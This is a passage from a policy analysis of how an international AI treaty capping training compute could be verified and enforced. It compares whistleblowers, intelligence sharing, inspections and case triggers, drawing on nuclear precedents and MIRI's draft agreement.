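Large AI projects employ many people who could report a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, not including most of the people who build and maintain data centres. An employee can explain what a project is for, which can't be seen in a satellite image. Scher suggests secure reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers' families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

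But a government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal team, and AI systems may soon do much of the work that now requires people. An informant may also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq's biological weapons. A whistleblower who brings files or names a building gives inspectors something to check.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit sources without the suspected state's permission. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also from MIRI, allows for states to share such findings with an international verification body. Harack and colleagues doubt how useful that would be in a dispute, because revealing an intercept can also reveal how the agency obtained it. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China,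 and on China to watch the United States. This would work as long as both wanted the treaty to last, but a small country could not tell whether an accusation was well founded or just suited the accuser.

### What could inspectors verify now?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues say a determined state could probably get around technical verification methods until research has advanced considerably. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already know about. They argue that if monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors can have the machines switched off and check that they stay off.

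These positions differ less than they seem to. Switching off the machines prevents a violation, but it doesn't verify compliance with a treaty that lets states keep training smaller models on them. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and a government might well refuse to let foreign inspectors shut down its data centres.

The researchers disagree more about human sources. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six main layers of verification. They consider whistleblower programmes the most ready to use of all, but say nobody knows how well they would work. Scher ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. Harack and colleagues think human sources are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. Their caution seems more justified for a secret government project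 than for a company whose staff can resign and talk to a journalist.

They also differ on hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think successful verification depends on finding them, and expect this to get harder because, as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need less computing. The cap will then have to fall, and smaller sites will be able to exceed it. Baker and colleagues see satellite images as only a supplement, and hope to find hidden chips mainly by tracking them from the factory and hearing from people involved.

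None of these judgements has been tested in practice. They are not fully independent either, since Miles Brundage is an author of both the Oxford and RAND studies and Scher contributed to the Oxford one. Much of the newer technical work is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, outlines a device that would record a data centre's network traffic in a way both sides could trust.

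### Why nuclear evidence is a poor guide

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles in Iran from a programme that had ended more than 15 years earlier, and plutonium samples from North Korea showed that its account of its reactor fuel was wrong. AI training leaves no comparable trace, because a finished model is a file of numbers with no reliable record of how much computing produced it, and a company can delete its training logs. Inspectors who arrived a year late might find the chips used for training now running models for customers. Companies would therefore have to record their work continuously from the day the treaty takes effect, so that the evidence exists before anyone suspects a breach.

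Legal and illegal work would also use the same machines. A uranium enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, but inspectors can tell which it made by testing a sample. Under a computing cap, ten legal training runs and one illegal run ten times as long could use the same building, chips and electricity. Inspectors could reliably tell them apart only from the workload records.

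Those records belong mostly to private companies and contain some of the companies' most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of data centres is much less sensitive than a description of what runs in them, so governments may find it fairly easy to agree on declarations but hard to agree on checking the cap. An accused government might not hold the evidence itself, and could truthfully say that it had not known what a company was doing.

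The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 suggest that an AI treaty could end up covering only activity visible to satellites if governments fear that inspections would expose their secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

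Refusal to cooperate would work well as evidence of an AI treaty breach, as it has in nuclear cases. In 1993 the IAEA's board could find North Korea in breach without knowing what was in its waste tank, because North Korea had refused an inspection that its agreement allowed. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. A diplomat with no technical training could understand that a data centre had stopped sending its records, and proving it would not require the company to reveal any secrets.

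## Who should start a noncompliance case under an AI treaty

Suppose a data centre stops sending its computing records to an AI treaty's inspectors. Someone needs the right to start a case, which can mean opening an inquiry or sending an accusation to the Security Council. A treaty can give those two rights to different people.

### Seven possible triggers

| Who starts the case | Best argument | Main objection | Closest precedent |
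|---|---|---|---|
| Any state party | Nobody can stop a government that has evidence | Governments almost never complain, except about enemies | The Biological Weapons Convention, used once |
| A group of states | No government faces the accused's anger alone | A victim without friends cannot start a case | The four governments that sued Greece in 1967 |
| The secretariat | It sees the records first and has no quarrel with the accused | Nobody elected it, and governments can put pressure on its head | The ozone treaty's secretariat |
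| A governing board, by vote | Governments must live with the consequences, so they should choose | Members protect allies or delay for the sake of diplomacy | The IAEA board |
| An expert panel | Its members understand the evidence and take no orders from ministers | Governments appoint them, and many AI experts have ties to the companies | The UN Committee against Torture, which can open a confidential inquiry itself |
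| An automatic rule | Nobody has to accuse anybody | A technical fault can look like a breach | The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran, though a state had to set it off |
| The state itself | It can learn of a breach first and fix it cheaply | A state that cheats on purpose will keep quiet | The ozone treaty, and Romania's disclosure of its plutonium experiment |

Drafters give up nothing by letting any state complain, since UN members can already bring complaints to the Security Council. Their main decision is whether anyone else can start a case too.

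Requiring several governments to bring a case together would screen out some malicious accusations, but perhaps not many. In 2022, seven states joined Russia in a statement sympathetic to its claims about Ukrainian laboratories. The rule would need to require more governments than that, or governments from several regions.

A government that loses a board vote can always claim that the strongest members arranged it. Iran's foreign ministry, for example, said the IAEA board had passed a resolution "under pressure from the US, Germany, France, and the UK", according to NEI Magazine. This claim is harder to make about a rule that applies to everyone.

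There is one precedent for letting a secretariat go to the Security Council without a vote. In its resolution endorsing the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Council asked the IAEA's Director General to report to the board and "in parallel to the Security Council at any time" if he had reasonable grounds for concern (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The precedent is narrow because the Council itself had asked for the reports and they concerned a single country that had accepted the deal.

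*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a proposal published by Uppsala University, argues that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because formal challenge inspections "go uninvoked when a violator has a great-power patron". That fits Syria but understates the problem, because chemical weapons challenge inspections have also gone unused against states without such a patron.

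Unusual activity is a poor basis for an automatic rule, though, because somebody has to decide what counts as unusual. Counting days without access is much simpler. For example, if inspectors have been kept out of a declared site for ten days, the case opens on the eleventh. A state could still get around the rule by admitting them on day nine each time, so the treaty should also count the total days without access over a year. It would also need an exception for real danger. Iran said after the 2025 bombing that safe access was impossible, and a machine could not have judged whether that was true.

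Self-reporting could be more useful for AI than it has been for weapons, because a company can break a computing cap without its government knowing, whereas a government that builds a secret bomb factory is hiding its own violation. An honest government that discovers a company's violation and expects lenient treatment has a good reason to report it before anyone else does.

### What the published proposals say

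*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI, contains the most detailed draft. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical staff would track chips and monitor training.

Under Article X of the draft, "Parties may request a challenge inspection", and the staff's own analysis can also lead the Executive Council to consider one. But every inspection needs "approval by consensus of the Executive Council", so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The procedure is strict for everyone else. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The host has a say in who the inspectors are, and no party has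 to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council, which decides whether the accused has complied. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It is hard to see how it could be neutral when the accused holds one of its two seats, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside.

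The draft says least about referral. It lists "Appeal to the UN Security Council for action" among the steps a party should normally try before resorting to stronger measures. It does not say whether a finding must come first or what evidence the appeal should contain, and it gives the technical staff no right to appeal. A commentary adds that the Executive Council's recommendations could also go to the UN.

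The stronger measures are called "Protective Actions", and they include sabotaging or bombing a data centre. A party may take them without the council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a member that had acted could block any criticism. Although the draft calls these actions a last resort, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre but not to attack one. A redraft should at least make inspecting a data centre easier than attacking it.

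MIRI's draft handles declared training better. Any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, and the staff can order a pause. A government with doubts can withhold its approval without accusing anyone. A party that discovers an illegal run "must report this training run" and halt it. Employees can also report directly to the staff, anonymously if they wish.

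Other proposals say less about who decides:

- Andersson Sundén and colleagues would allow inspections after an anomaly, at a state's request, or as routine visits to the most important sites. They do not say who would make a finding or refer it.
- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sets out a ladder of responses. A first breach brings closer monitoring, and a lasting one costs the offender its certification. Serious or repeated breaches go to "a multilateral enforcement body", as the IAEA board reports states to the Council.
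- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) wants a global oversight body and takes the nuclear route, through the IAEA and the Security Council, as its model.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Random selection removes the need for an accuser at declared sites.

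The technical side of these agreements has received more attention than the procedure. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include challenge inspections and five protect whistleblowers. They deliberately leave out the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violations.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals that would make accusations less important. Each signatory would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their development by withholding it. Withholding a key would both trigger enforcement and impose the penalty, and a government could easily misuse this power in an unrelated dispute. Finke assumes that such keys will not be available and that violators would face sanctions, the Security Council and damage to their reputation.

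The other idea is openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The scenario relies mainly on each country letting the other see all its AI research, according to *total research transparency would be nice*. Rival researchers would then notice many breaches themselves, but they would miss work that a government had kept out of the shared system, which is the work most likely to need a formal case.

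### One breach, two routes

An example helps show what the choice of trigger depends on. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁷ operations. A company in State A does a slightly larger run, which takes about five months on 100,000 H100 chips in a declared data centre. The company tells inspectors that the chips are serving customers. State B is a rival with good intelligence.

**All the probabilities here are invented** to show how the parts of the example fit together. They are not forecasts. A finding counts as "accepted" if most governments outside the two states' alliances believe it. The example leaves out the Council's decision, because a veto would block either route.

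| Step | Complaint clause | Agency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the breach | 50% | 40% |
| A case starts, if somebody has detected it | 10% | 50% |
| Others accept the finding, if a case starts | 30% | 60% |
| All three happen | 1.5% | 12% |

The agency route is eight times better, even though the agency is less likely to notice the breach. Most of the difference comes from the second step. Ten per cent is, if anything, too high for the complaint clause, since many suspected breaches of arms control treaties never led to a complaint.

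Changing one or two numbers at a time shows how firm this ranking is:

| Changed assumption | Complaint clause | Agency referral |
|---|---|---|
| States A and B are already enemies, so B complains 60% of the time | 9% | 12% |
| The run takes place at a hidden site, which B detects 40% of the time and the agency 5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| The site is hidden and the states are enemies | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| State A can usually block the agency's case, which starts 5% of the time | 1.5% | 1.2% |
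| Others distrust the agency and accept its findings 10% of the time | 1.5% | 2% |

The ranking reverses when the site is hidden and the accuser is hostile. It also reverses when a rule lets the accused stop the agency's case, as MIRI's consensus rule roughly does for the United States and China. An agency that needs the accused's permission to bring a case is no more useful than a complaint clause, and it costs much more to run.

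The hidden-site result also assumes that State B doesn't share its intelligence with the agency. If B shared everything, and the two sources were independent, the agency would learn of the hidden site 43% of the time, and its overall chance would rise to about 13%. A right to receive tips from governments may therefore matter as much as the right to open a case.

So far the example contains only real breaches. Now suppose there are 1,000 country-years without a breach and 50 with one. Both routes produce a false case in 1% of the years without a breach. Others believe 10% of the false complaints but only 5% of the agency's false cases, because inspectors have looked. The last row adds an agency whose computers open a case at every anomaly, producing false cases in 10% of the years without a breach.

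| Route | Real breaches taken up | False cases | Correct findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint clause | 2.5 | 10 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Agency, staff decide | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Agency, every anomaly | 20 | 100 | 12 | 5 |

In the example, more than half of the findings accepted under the complaint clause are wrong. This is because governments start so few true cases that the false ones outnumber them, not because governments lie more than inspectors.

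The fully automatic agency catches twice as many breaches as the one whose staff decide, but makes ten times as many mistakes. With these numbers, the automatic agency is better only if the harm from a wrong finding is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a correct one. After Iraq, few people would want to assume that. An alarm that only prompts a private question to the operator is easier to justify, since a hundred unnecessary questions would do little harm.

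The example also ignores time, and a finding that comes too late may be useless. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of cheating to catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six. Any delay in responding uses up some of that time. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

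Gan's numbers are also illustrative, but the point about delay doesn't depend on them. If an AI agency delayed for 15 months, as the IAEA board did over Iran, the cheating country in this model would have caught up before the agency sent its report to the Security Council.

### The United States and China as suspects, witnesses and judges

The United States and China have the most advanced AI, so they have the most opportunity to break a cap. They also have much of the intelligence that could expose a breach. Each can veto any action in the Security Council, so no treaty rule about who starts a case can make the Council punish them.

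A case could still matter, because the main deterrent for either country would be its rival rather than the Council. In Gan's model, each country restarts its own development once it learns that the other has breached the treaty. The two governments could do this without an agency if each trusted its own intelligence. But if Washington announced that China had cheated and that American companies were therefore resuming training, other governments would want to know whether the accusation was true or an excuse. Only an inspectorate that both countries had let in could tell them.

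The United States and China have so far agreed to much milder measures. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

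An incident channel is a form of self-reporting, the trigger that threatens a government least. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would go little further. They want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, not become an arms control deal. The American think tank IFP would use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. NIPP (2026), another American institute, doubts that any agreement would bind Beijing, arguing that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to prevent enforcement. American behaviour in the Council gives Chinese officials similar grounds to doubt the United States.

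The Cold War suggests that rivals can accept intrusive checks if they do the inspecting themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years under a 1987 treaty, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In their data on 33 treaties, the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors about half the time.

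Washington and Beijing would therefore probably accept self-reporting and reciprocal inspections of declared data centres, with each free to leave if it lost confidence. They might accept an international staff that opens technical inquiries, as long as it applied the same rules to both and protected company secrets. China would find it awkward to oppose such a staff on principle, because it complained in 2026 that the IAEA board was politicizing a technical matter. Neither government would probably accept a staff that could find it in breach and refer it to the Security Council without a vote.

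A treaty could exempt these two countries from referral and apply it to all the others, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats five nuclear powers differently. That might help stop a third country from catching up in secret. But smaller states would resent the exemption, and it would cover the two countries best placed to do what the treaty forbids.

### Combining the triggers

No single trigger covers both a false record at a declared site and a secret site that only spies know about. A combined procedure could work like this:

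1. Any state party may ask the inspectorate for a technical inquiry, without making an accusation and without its name becoming public.
2. The secretariat may open the same kind of inquiry itself, and must do so after a set number of days without access.
3. The inspectors report what they measured, what they could not check and how the state responded. The secretariat publishes the report, with the state's reply and without trade secrets.
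4. The report goes to the Security Council unless three-quarters of the governing board objects within two weeks. Neither the accused nor a state that requested the inquiry may vote.

In the invented example, this would raise the chance of detecting a breach at a declared site to 70%, if the agency and State B work from independent sources. If the agency's other two numbers stayed the same, the overall chance would rise from 12% for the agency alone to 21%. In practice the sources would overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

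The fourth step applies the chemical treaty's red-light rule to referral. On a board of 35, with the accused and one requesting state unable to vote, 27 of the other 33 would have to object to block a referral. Under this rule, the three IAEA board members that voted against the finding on Iran in June 2025 could not have held up a referral. In 2003, when almost all members preferred to wait, there might have been 27 votes to hold the report back. The rule would prevent a minority from protecting an ally while leaving room for diplomacy that nearly everyone supports.

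It would also remove the threat of referral as a bargaining tool, which seems to have kept Iran cooperating before 2006. Losing a state's cooperation would hurt an AI inspectorate even more than it hurt the IAEA, because the inspectorate depends on continuous records. Sending minor breaches to the Council "for information" and giving states a short period to correct a breach before the report went out would each reduce the provocation somewhat.

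The strongest resistance would come from people who fear an unaccountable agency, and their fear has some basis. Staff who can open an inquiry into any large AI company could harass one company and spare another, or leak secrets worth billions. They might also hope to work for the companies they inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

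The danger of such an agency depends mostly on what an inquiry can lead to. If the staff can only ask questions, visit sites and publish measurements, a biased inquiry wastes time and embarrasses its target. The head of the technical staff in MIRI's draft would have much more power, and could even change the training limits for 30 days without anyone's approval. Governments that accept this would have little reason to object to letting the agency open inquiries.

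Several checks would help without giving the accused country a veto. The board could close an inquiry by majority vote, but would have to publish its reasons. A small panel of outside experts could review the measurements before publication. The secretariat could publish a list of every inquiry it opens, including those that find nothing, so that anyone could count its false alarms and see whether it favours one country. Its head could serve a single long term, and so would have less to gain from pleasing governments.

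Governments are not very accountable for their own accusations either. Voters could not remove Colin Powell's sources, and Russia faced no formal penalty for repeatedly presenting the same rejected evidence. An inspectorate with published methods would be easier to correct than an intelligence service.

If the United States and China would not accept every provision, negotiators should give up automatic referral to the Security Council before they give up publication of the agency's reports. Any UN member can take a published report to the Council the next day under Article 35, so referral by the agency mainly spares governments from making the complaint in their own names. Without a published report, an accuser would again have to ask other countries to trust its intelligence.
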